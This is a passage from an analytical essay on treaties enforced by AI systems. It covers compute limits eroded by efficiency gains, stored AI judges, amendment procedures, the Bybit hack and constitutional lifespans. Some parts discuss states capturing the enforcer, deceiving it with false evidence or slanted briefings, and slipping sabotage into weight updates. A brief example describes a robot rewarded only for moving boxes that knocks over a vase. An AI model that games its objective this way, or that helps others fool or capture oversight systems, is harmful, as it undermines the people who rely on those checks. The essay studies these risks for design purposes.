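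In the essay's example, the deal gives each state 5,000 units of resources. Suppose that capturing the enforcer would give A all 10,000, while a failed attempt would leave it with 1. If A cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, measured by their base-10 logarithm, then the deal is worth about 3.7 to it, a successful capture 4 and a failed one 0. A would therefore attempt capture only if its chance of success were above roughly 92%. A government that valued every unit equally would attempt it if the chance were above about 50%.

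But those figures assume that A always loses almost everything if it fails. If B discovers only one failed attempt in ten, and A otherwise keeps its 5,000 units, even the more cautious government would try once its chance of success passed about 55%. If B discovers only one in a hundred, the threshold falls to about 11%. Joint design makes success less likely, but the states also need a reliable way to discover failed attempts.

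A more powerful enforcer would also be more tempting to deceive, because instead of capturing the enforcer, A could use false evidence to turn it against B.

Another approach is to keep the gain from cheating small, so that a weaker enforcer is enough. Forethought's essay describes an arrangement in which both states grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The states might also agree to remain vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences against nuclear missiles, which made a first strike less attractive.

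For A and B, this could mean limiting both training runs and protections against the penalty, such as hidden stocks of chips. The enforcer would need only enough power to correct small imbalances, so capturing it would be worth less. But according to the essay, a state might secretly accumulate the technologies it needed to break away. The gain from cheating could then jump before the enforcer detected any breach.

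## Do fixed rules keep their meaning as the world changes?

The treaty between A and B forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The governments chose this limit as a proxy for danger because, when they signed, training a model that frightened them took at least that much computing. Code verification can show that the limit in the program is still 10²⁶. The meters may also be accurate and the penalty severe, but none of this ensures that training a dangerous model still takes that much computing.

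A rule can lose its purpose in other ways. Someone may invent something that its categories don't cover, or a thing it refers to may no longer exist. The rule may also keep working exactly as written after the arrangement it served has collapsed.

### What the limit is worth after five years

Researchers keep finding ways to train AI models with less computing, through better algorithms and data. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations t years after signing achieves what would have taken gᵗ × 10²⁶ operations at signing. With a threefold improvement each year, a legal run after five years achieves what would have taken 243 times as much computing at signing. With a sixfold improvement, the figure is about 7,800.

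The same arithmetic applies to secret sites. In the earlier example, a hidden site with 5,000 chips needed about 19 months to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations. After five years of threefold annual improvement, it could train an equally capable model in 2.4 days, and after five years of sixfold annual improvement, in less than two hours. Both runs would be far below the limit, so even an enforcer that detected them would not count them as too large.

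Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering limits on computing and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, such limits would probably become unworkable. Scher and Thiergart add that hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Combined with threefold yearly efficiency gains, that would make a given capability about 900 times cheaper to train after five years, so many more organisations could afford it.

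### How fast efficiency is improving

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and others, who in 2024 analysed language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher but very uncertain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F through C = k log F + b, where b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give about a sixfold fall per year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result greatly. Estimating k from one family of Meta's models gives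 a fourfold fall, while using another gives a twentyfold fall.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least computing, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decline across levels was sixteenfold a year, while the weighted average was sixtyfold. Its author expected a decline of about twentyfold over the following year.

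Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares both results with earlier ones and estimates roughly tenfold, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". More recent work has not narrowed the range. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of about threefold, based on the falling price of running openly available models.

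| Estimate | Central rate per year | Stated range | Value of a run at the limit after five years, relative to signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 243 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | about 7,800 times |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 100,000 times |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 3.2 million times |

The last column assumes that past rates would continue under a limit, and they might not. Some methods save more computing in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from using existing methods in ever larger runs, which the treaty would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only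 while computing keeps growing, so capability eventually stagnates if that growth stops. But it also suggests that researchers confined to small runs might learn to make much better use of them. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computing, perhaps because of better data.

So the true multiplier after five years could be well below 243. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, the multiplier would be 32 after five years and about 1,000 after ten, which is too large for a treaty meant to last.

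The drafters could instead write a falling limit into the program, dividing it by three each year. That schedule would still be a fixed rule, based on a guess about how fast efficiency will improve. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit would be 32 times too loose after five years, and if it only doubled each year, the limit would be more than seven times too strict. Even if the threefold guess were correct, the limit would fall in those five years to about 4 × 10²³ operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The inspectors would then have to watch far more places than when the treaty began.

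A limit on capability itself would avoid this problem if anyone could measure capability reliably, but it could still weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that pause AI development at a fixed level while their stock of chips doubles every six months. If the weaker state cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have more chips. The other state therefore has less time to respond and has to pay for closer monitoring. In the paper's main example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth from month 18.9, and halving its price postpones this to month 31.8. These dates depend on illustrative assumptions, but the mechanism doesn't require better algorithms.

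### A weapon that the definition didn't list

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how a new technology can fall outside an old category even when the drafters anticipated it. The United States and the Soviet Union defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They banned the development, testing and deployment of such systems in space. They also knew that lasers or other inventions might one day do the same job, so they said in an agreed statement that they would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if any appeared.

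In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop missile defences, including some in space. Two years later his administration reinterpreted the treaty, arguing that its definition covered only the technologies of 1972, since otherwise the separate statement about future ones would have been unnecessary. This reading would let the United States develop and test a laser in space, and require Soviet agreement only to deploy it. Opponents, including Senator Sam Nunn, replied that the word "currently" showed that the list only gave examples, so the ban on space-based systems covered lasers too.

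The administration said it would keep its programme within the stricter reading for the time being, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The treaty's text did not change during the dispute. The main argument for exempting new inventions rested on the clause that the drafters had added to deal with them.

The term "training run" could cause a similar argument. Barnett points out that developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and the treaty's limit does not count those operations. A could say that the treaty regulates only training, while B could say that the two governments meant to limit dangerous capability, which developers at the time achieved through training.

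### A benchmark that ceased to exist

For decades, lenders around the world based interest rates on LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which averaged the rates a group of large banks estimated they would pay to borrow from one another. A company might agree to pay LIBOR plus 2%, and the rate on its loan would rise and fall with the market. But banks gradually stopped making many of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to describe, and regulators arranged to end it. The main dollar rates ended in their original form in June 2023.

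Many older contracts had no sensible provision for LIBOR's end. Some required the parties to use the last published figure if LIBOR was unavailable, which made sense for a day's interruption. If LIBOR ended permanently, that clause would turn a variable rate into a fixed one for the rest of the loan. A program could have applied the clause without error and produced a result that neither party had wanted.

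In 2022, the United States passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act, which replaced LIBOR in contracts that lacked a workable alternative. The replacement rate is based on actual overnight loans secured by government debt, plus a fixed adjustment because such loans are safer and usually carry lower interest. For the three-month rate, the adjustment is 0.26161 percentage points. British regulators required some LIBOR rates to be published for a while under the old name but with a new formula. A program reading that data feed might not have detected that the number now measured something else.

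The treaty also depends on things that may not last, such as a particular inspection agency, a body that certifies the meters, or a standard way of counting operations. Congress could repair millions of loans because it had authority over lenders and borrowers, but no legislature has such authority over A and B.

### A program that worked while the currency failed

TerraUSD was a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. It was backed by a software rule instead of dollars in a bank. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, a second currency whose price could move freely. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. Such purchases were supposed to push the price back up.

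The exchange worked only as long as people wanted LUNA. Suppose the market values all existing LUNA at $20 billion, and holders of 10 billion TerraUSD exchange them at once at the current price. They will then own a third of the enlarged supply, and if its total value stays at $20 billion, they will have received about 67 cents for each TerraUSD. If confidence has already fallen and all LUNA is worth only $2 billion, they will own five-sixths of the supply but will have received only about 17 cents for each TerraUSD. Because people who exchange later may receive less, everyone has a reason to exchange sooner, and the new LUNA this creates lowers the price further.

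In May 2022 this happened within days. The software created LUNA in enormous quantities, as its rules required, and the two currencies lost about $45 billion in value. The exchange had no bug for a code check to find. TerraUSD had also briefly fallen below one dollar in 2021, and its recovery gave people too much confidence in the design. Its co-founder Do Kwon later admitted that he had misled investors by concealing a trading firm's role in the recovery.

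The treaty could fail similarly if A paid its bond in its own currency. The enforcer could transfer every unit to B, but A could print more, and the units might buy very little after a crisis. Events outside the treaty could also make it obsolete. If a third state that never signed trained a model far above the limit, the enforcer would still correctly report that A and B were complying, and would penalise either of them for trying to catch up.

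### Changes that a party brings about

A can also cause some of these changes deliberately. The treaty lets it pay researchers to make training more efficient. It could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capability and took about 3% as much computation to train. If A had a model from before the treaty that took 10²⁷ operations to train, and could achieve the same ratio, it could train a nearly as capable one with 3 × 10²⁵. That run would be legal, although a result from a small early model may not carry over to a large one.

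The penalty encourages this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a finding from economics that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from everything else, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice. Similarly, a larger bond gives A a stronger reason to stay below 10²⁶ operations and to get as much capability as it can from each one. So better enforcement of the limit could make it obsolete sooner.

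A may even know about a loophole before it signs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that someone with private information about a gap in a contract may keep quiet to preserve their advantage. Parties can also manipulate the measure directly. Traders at several banks persuaded colleagues to submit LIBOR estimates that suited the traders' positions, and the banks paid billions of dollars in fines.

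Barnett suggests restricting research that would undermine the limit, and checking compliance partly through regular interviews with researchers. Fairly few people can yet advance the most capable models, so a government might find it hard to move many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Such checks would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. The restriction would also extend the treaty beyond what meters can measure, to matters that require human judgment.

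### Why the drafters can't write a complete rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the uncertainty at the edges of general words their "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart attributed this uncertainty partly to rule-makers' ignorance of the future and partly to aims they have never made precise. They haven't had to decide how much of the park's quiet they would give up for children's pleasure until someone brings a toy car.

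When A and B signed, large computations and dangerous models went together, so they didn't need to decide which they were limiting and may never have done so. An enforcer that looks for their original intention on this point may find that they had none.

Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that almost nobody can write one because people can't imagine every situation, thinking through the ones they can imagine takes a lot of work, and some facts are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Even a contract to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday" leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

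Someone must therefore have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, found that the parties gain most in total when this right goes to the one whose unregulated decisions matter more to the result. This rule suits a business whose owner keeps the profit from good decisions. In the treaty, A's decisions about its own research matter a great deal, but if A exploited a gap, it would keep the benefit while B bore much of the danger.

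A fixed program also gives this right to someone, perhaps without the drafters noticing. If the enforcer allows everything the treaty doesn't forbid, whoever invents a new method decides how to use it. If it forbids new methods until both states approve them, each state can block the other's research, including harmless research.

People manage with incomplete contracts because outside norms also guide them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room where a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows how a court, an employer or a neighbour would regard breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a way to consult these norms. Two rival states share fewer of them than a worker and an employer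 do, and disputes about the treaty are most likely where the states share the fewest.

### When the old concepts no longer fit

Sometimes a word in a rule loses its clear meaning altogether, not just in borderline cases. An AI agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world. If the agent then adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things, it faces what de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines through the motion of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

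De Blanc tested a possible solution on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five. His program searched for a translation between the two models that made their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. The best translation matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent's goal therefore became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

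The search gave different answers from different starting points, and de Blanc kept the best of ten answers. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The example also made the search easier, because the agent could see when it was at an end of the corridor, whichever model it used.

A treaty's concepts may not have such landmarks. Suppose AI systems stop having a separate training stage and instead learn a little every day, using 10²³ operations a day. Such a system will break the limit after 1,000 days if the enforcer adds up all its operations since the first day, but never if the enforcer counts each day's learning as a separate run. The old rule doesn't determine which count is right, because A and B wrote it when training had a beginning and an end.

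*AGI and Lock-in* treats such crises as a special case of a wider problem, which is that an AI system can change as a result of processing new information correctly. Storing several copies of a program and correcting any differences can keep it unchanged and running properly for a very long time, but this doesn't protect against that kind of change. An AI system has to learn about the world to act in it, and its goals depend on concepts that may shift as it learns. Freezing the enforcer's weights would limit these shifts, but the enforcer would still have to read about new technology, and what it read could affect how it applied the old rules' wording.

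### A stored mind as judge

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to preserve an interpreter as well as the text of an agreement. Before the agreement took effect, its makers would spend a long time discussing its purpose and difficult cases with an AI system. The institution would then store that system unchanged. Whenever an unclear case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a decision. The copy would have had no time to drift, because its only experience since the agreement would be the briefing.

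This deals with new situations much better than a fixed number does. Such a judge could recognise that a run of 10²⁵ operations now produces the kind of model that the two governments had feared, or sensibly replace a benchmark that no longer exists. It would have more trouble where the parties had never formed a common intention. By 1985 even the Americans who had negotiated the ABM Treaty disagreed about what it meant. Gerard Smith, who led their delegation, rejected the new reading, while Paul Nitze, another member, supported it. Copies of both men's minds made in 1972 might have disagreed too.

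The judge's decision also depends on how someone describes the new world to it. Suppose A has just trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A briefing might describe the run as within the limit and based on a method that anyone may study, or it might describe the model as able to do what would have taken 2 × 10²⁸ operations at signing. Both descriptions could be true, like the accurate but misleading ones that A could write for the original enforcer. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that different summaries of a complex situation could lead to different judgments.

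Its answer is to start many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. The institution should suspect that something has gone wrong if the verdict depends on the order, or if a less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and is sure that the better-informed copy has broken the original rule. These are useful warning signs, but a majority vote can hide the uncertainty they reveal. Suppose 60% of the possible briefings would lead a copy to find a breach. One randomly briefed copy would then find a breach 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 independently briefed copies would find one about 98% of the time. The vote makes the outcome more predictable, but the question is still just as close, so the parties should see how the copies divided as well as the result.

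When the copies can't resolve a disagreement, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests choosing an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, or even preventing the technological changes that raise such questions. A world government might be able to do that. A and B would have a harder time, because they may disagree about which option is cautious. A can finish training if the enforcer postpones its decision, while B gains time if the enforcer orders A to stop.

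### What the hash tells the parties

For the original rule, A and B can work out the verdict in advance for every possible reading. Anything up to 10²⁶ is legal and anything above it is a breach, and the hash confirms that the program still applies this rule. With the stored judge, the verdict is v = f(w, d), where w is the judge's weights and d is the description of the case. The hash fixes w, but d will describe inventions that don't exist when the parties sign, so they can't calculate v in advance.

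Before signing, the two governments could test the judge on invented disputes. The results would give them evidence of how it would rule in similar cases, but they need a judge mainly for cases they did not foresee.

People rely on human courts despite the same limitation, but courts also have appeals, published precedents and judges whom the public can question. Treaties often include review clauses, and international law sometimes releases states from them when circumstances change fundamentally, but both restore some of the human discretion that the AI enforcer was supposed to remove.

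A compromise would let the judge decide only within limits that ordinary code enforces. For example, the treaty could require the judge to lower the cap each year by a factor of at least two and at most six, depending on how fast efficiency had improved. At signing, both states would know that the cap after five years would be between about 1.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the judge could lower the cap just as fast. If it improved tenfold, the cap would still be about 13 times too loose after five years, compared with 100,000 times for the fixed limit. A wider range would allow the judge to follow faster progress, but the parties would know less about what they were agreeing to.

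The same approach could apply to new categories. The judge might have the power to suspend an unfamiliar kind of AI development for 90 days while the governments negotiated, but not to take A's bond for it. A would then risk only a delay from a judgment that nobody could predict. B would have to accept that A might get what it wanted through a sufficiently new method without triggering the full penalty.

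## Does a power to amend the enforcer help or undo the commitment?

A judge with limited powers can adjust the training cap but can't repair a fault in the enforcer's own software. That repair requires amendment power, which is the agreed ability of certain parties to change the enforcer's rules or software.

If nobody can change the enforcer, A could lose its bond to a programming error that both governments recognise. Giving some group the power to change it allows such errors to be corrected, but the treaty then binds A only as firmly as that group resists A's offers, threats and tricks. Even if the treaty doesn't provide for amendment, people can still refuse to accept a program's output, as most of the Ethereum community did after the theft from The DAO. With a written procedure, both states at least know in advance who may make changes and how.

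### What the software check shows after an amendment

Suppose A and B replace version 1 of the enforcer with version 2. Each state compiles the new source, computes its hash and replaces the old hash in the treaty. A's machine then reports the new hash and passes every check. It would also pass if A had bribed officials in B to approve a version that ignored one of A's data centres. The check compares the running program with whatever the holders of the amendment power last approved, which may no longer reflect the terms the two governments signed.

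Code verification does help protect the amendment procedure. The designers could program the enforcer to accept an update only if both states have signed it and twelve months have passed since its publication. B can verify that this rule is in the code, but can't verify in the same way who controls the signing keys or whether the people who use them understand what they are signing.

Updates to the model's weights are especially hard to approve, because reviewers can't compare the old and new versions line by line, as they could with source code. Each new model would need as much testing as the original. If every yearly update had a 1% chance of containing sabotage that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such update in ten years would be about 10%.

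### Rules, discretion and escape clauses

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can end up worse off by always doing what seems best at the time than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Even if it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there, people who expect it to reconsider will build anyway, because once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible decision. The Nobel Prize committee (2004) described this as a fundamental problem of time consistency that affects many policy decisions.

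An amendable penalty has the same weakness. Suppose the penalty for a breach is a shutdown of A's data centres, which would cost A 100 and give B nothing. After cheating, A can offer B 30 to approve an amendment that cancels the shutdown, and B gains by accepting. If the chances of detection and of successful enforcement are both 0.9, as before, A's expected penalty falls from 81 to about 24. B's freedom to waive the penalty therefore removes most of the deterrence B wanted from it.

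A bond that goes to B is less vulnerable, since B has no reason to give up 100 for 30. The drafters could also rule that no amendment applies to a breach that has already happened, and make that rule unamendable.

There is also a case for leaving some discretion. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos modelled a person who wants to save, expects to be tempted to spend, and will later learn about needs that nobody can foresee. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and that under some conditions this minimum is the only requirement. Their model concerns one person's conflicting wishes, not two rival states, but a treaty could take a similar form, with the governments free to adjust the training limit as long as it never rose above a fixed ceiling.

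Trade agreements often include an escape clause, which lets a government suspend an obligation temporarily. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) modelled such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. A government under sudden pressure from a domestic industry can use the clause to raise a trade barrier if it accepts an agreed penalty. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, and break the agreement instead if it is too high.

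In the treaty between A and B, the clause might let A exceed the training limit openly in return for a fee. Suppose A would normally gain 20 from an oversized run, but 150 in a rare emergency. The expected penalty of 81 would not stop A from cheating in the emergency. A fee above 20 would discourage routine use, and a fee below 81 would make declaring a run openly cheaper than cheating secretly. At a fee of 60, A would use the clause only in the emergency, and B would know about the run and receive compensation. But if A's ordinary gain grew by 30% a year, it would exceed the fee during the fifth year.

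A more serious objection is that a government can remove a trade barrier later, but it can't reliably undo the training of a dangerous model once copies exist. An escape clause is therefore better suited to obligations that can be suspended with little lasting harm, such as a deadline for repairing meters, than to the training limit itself.

### Who may approve a change

Each way of organising amendments protects against a different danger and gives someone an advantage.

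| Design | What it protects against | Whom it empowers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | One state rewriting the terms alone | Whichever state gains from leaving a fault uncorrected |
| Supermajority of key holders | Deadlock, or the loss of a key | The neutral key holders |
| Delayed effect | Surprise and hasty approval | Whoever benefits from the old rule during the delay |
| Expiry and renewal | An early mistake that lasts for ever | Whichever state is stronger at renewal |
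| Outside arbiter | Deadlock between the two states | The arbiter and anyone who can influence it |
| Voiding rule set in advance | A deal that was foolish from the start | Whoever builds or briefs the judge that applies the rule |

Requiring unanimous consent stops A from escaping the treaty without B's agreement, but it also lets A block updates that the treaty needs. If better training methods have made the limit of 10²⁶ operations far too loose and A is ahead in research, A can veto a lower limit and increase its lead every year. The design also assumes that both states can refuse freely. If A becomes much stronger, it may be able to force B to consent.

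Adding neutral key holders can break a deadlock, but only by letting outsiders help overrule one of the parties. Suppose there are seven keys, of which A and B hold two each and three neutral states hold one each. If an amendment needs five signatures, A and the three neutral states can impose it on B. If it needs six, at least one must come from A and one from B, so either party can block it. The drafters can't choose a threshold that both protects B from amendments it opposes and prevents B from blocking them.

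A delay gives the losing side time to object or prepare, but it also slows corrections. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a limit that was right when the two states approved it will be six times too loose when it takes effect a year later. Either state might have the power to suspend penalties for two weeks in response to an urgent fault, while the enforcer continues to record breaches. That would stop an erroneous transfer without giving A two weeks of immunity.

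An arbiter can change what a treaty requires without changing any software, by deciding what the treaty's words mean. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving treaties for AI agents their own rules of interpretation and arbitral bodies. But if the enforcer has to follow an arbiter's rulings, those rulings effectively amend the treaty, and no one can tell from the hash what they will be.

### How three approvals failed at Bybit

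Requiring several signatures protects an amendment procedure only if the signers know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that required approval from at least three people. The attackers altered what those people saw. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that all the signers used the same compromised interface. They thought they were authorising routine transactions, but they were replacing the program that controlled the wallet with one that gave the attackers control. According to BlockSec's *Bybit $1.5B Hack* (2025), the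 wallet's permissions were not at fault.

The wallet was a small program that stored the address of a second program, which contained the rules. The signers approved a change to that address. The wallet's own code stayed the same, so a check of that code alone would have found nothing wrong.

If the three signers each had an independent 5% chance of missing a deceptive request, all three would miss only one in 8,000. But one interface misled all three, so the extra signatures added little protection. This was a common-cause failure, like a design flaw that affects every meter.

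Two rival states have an advantage here because each can examine a proposed update with its own equipment and compile it from source. They could lose that advantage if officials on both sides relied on a summary from the same engineering team, who might describe a change to the penalty rules as a security fix. A delay before the update took effect would give others time to notice the change, but only if someone outside the approval process examined the signed update itself.

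### Expiry and the race for a better position

A and B could sign a temporary treaty instead of amending a permanent one. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests a first agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, which matters if leaders don't fully understand or trust the AI advice they receive.

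The essay gives the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be to them, and this provision may have made the treaty possible. The treaty had no expiry date, so when the 30 years were up in 1991 and no party asked for the review, it continued.

The essay also raises a strong objection to fixed terms: the state that is stronger at renewal can demand a better deal. In its earlier example, the winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and at even odds each state valued going without a deal as much as a guaranteed 100 units. If A's chance of winning has risen to 90% by the time the treaty expires, going without a deal is worth about 4,000 units to A and about 2.5 to B. An equal split of 5,000 each would still benefit both, but A could demand nearly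 everything and B would be better off accepting than letting the treaty lapse.

Both states can foresee this when they sign. As the expiry date approaches, each has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, and the essay warns that the original deal might then break down. If the old terms continued until the states agreed on new ones, there would be no deadline, but whichever state the old terms favoured could block any change.

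### Changed circumstances

The law already releases people from some promises when circumstances change. During the Second World War, for example, lighting restrictions could make a business's long lease on a neon sign almost useless. A court might excuse the business from the remaining payments even if the lease did not mention war.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) gives states a narrow version of this excuse. A state may leave or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state can't use this excuse if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

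A 1997 ruling by the International Court of Justice shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, and Hungary later ended the treaty, citing political changes and new environmental knowledge among its reasons. The court rejected this argument because the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen and the treaty already contained clauses for adjusting to change.

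Improvements in training efficiency would probably fail the same test, because both governments expected them when they signed. A might have a better argument if a third state unexpectedly trained a far more powerful model. But even if a court released A from the treaty, the enforcer would still take A's bond for breaking the limit unless its designers had programmed it to act on the court's decision. In that case the court would have some power to amend the enforcer too, so B would care who appointed the judges.

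Forethought's essay, discussing deals between individuals, suggests that the parties could agree to void their contract if a specified future AI model decided that the contract had been poorly conceived. The model would have to distinguish a mistake that was avoidable at the time from regret about the outcome. Under a treaty, whichever state had done worse would have a strong incentive to present its regret as a mistake. A and B also could not use a hash to specify the future model, because its weights would not exist when they signed the treaty. They would have to agree on a way of choosing the model, and the state that led in AI development might have more influence over the choice.

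### What constitutions suggest about flexibility

National constitutions provide some evidence about whether easier amendment makes an agreement last longer. As with treaties between great powers, no outside authority enforces them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutions they counted, 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years.

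The researchers measured how easy each constitution was to amend by predicting its amendment rate from its procedures. They based these predictions on estimates of how different procedures affected the chance of an amendment in a given year, allowing for wars, coups, wealth and other influences. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of surviving to age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. The yearly risk of ending was also about 43% lower for constitutions that courts could interpret.

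They explain this with the example of a leader who wants more power than a constitution grants. If the leader can change the constitution legally, there is less reason to abolish it. Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years by 2014, and Ginsburg and Melton gave much of the credit to how easy it is to change, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). But the same article notes that parliament can vote on an amendment only after the general election that follows its proposal, so one group of politicians can't both propose and adopt it without facing voters.

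The statistical evidence is limited because countries with flexible constitutions may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. Elkins and colleagues also filled gaps in their data with averages, which can make weak results look stronger. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton later found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted change better than the amendment rule did. A and B could not measure their own amendment culture this way because they would have no earlier enforcer.

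More importantly for the treaty, a constitution can survive even when a promise in it is removed. Elkins and colleagues describe presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who obtained amendments lifting their own term limits. Each of those constitutions survived in the data, but the commitment had failed for anyone who had relied on the term limit. Similarly, A could persuade or pressure B into removing the penalties, and the enforcer could still run for 50 years and pass every software check.

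The treaty could therefore make technical definitions, such as how to count operations, fairly easy to amend, and the penalties much harder. But a difficult procedure does not guarantee that a promise will last. When Presidents Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela could not get the amendments they wanted, they replaced the whole constitution. Mexico, by contrast, has kept the one-term limit for presidents in its 1917 constitution since 1933, when it restored the limit after loosening it in the 1920s. Elkins and colleagues attribute the limit's strength largely to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. A new treaty between suspicious rivals would start with little legitimacy.

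## How much credibility does code verification add?

B has to decide whether to sign the treaty before it knows what will go wrong, so it needs a rough idea of how much a passed software check should raise its confidence. Three simple models produce rather different estimates. All their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has run an AI enforcer for years and counted its failures.

### If every part has to work

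In the first model, A forfeits its bond after a breach of the treaty only if the software, the inputs, the infrastructure, the means of enforcement and the meaning of the rules all hold up. B estimates the chance that each one will, assuming that everything above it in the table has, and multiplies the five estimates.

| Requirement | Without the software check | With the software check |
|---|---|---|
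| Software | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Inputs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infrastructure | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Means of enforcement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Meaning of the rules | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All five | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The check adds 19 percentage points, which is a lot for one safeguard. But the last four estimates multiply to 0.654, so B's overall confidence can't exceed that even if B is completely certain about the software. Raising the software figure again, from 0.99 to 0.999, would add only about 0.6 percentage points, while raising confidence in the meaning of the rules from 0.85 to 0.95 would add nearly eight.

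The check is also worth more when the other parts are sound. If the last four estimates multiplied to only 0.2, the same improvement in the software would add about six points instead of 19. B therefore can't use the check to make up for bad meters or an unreliable bank.

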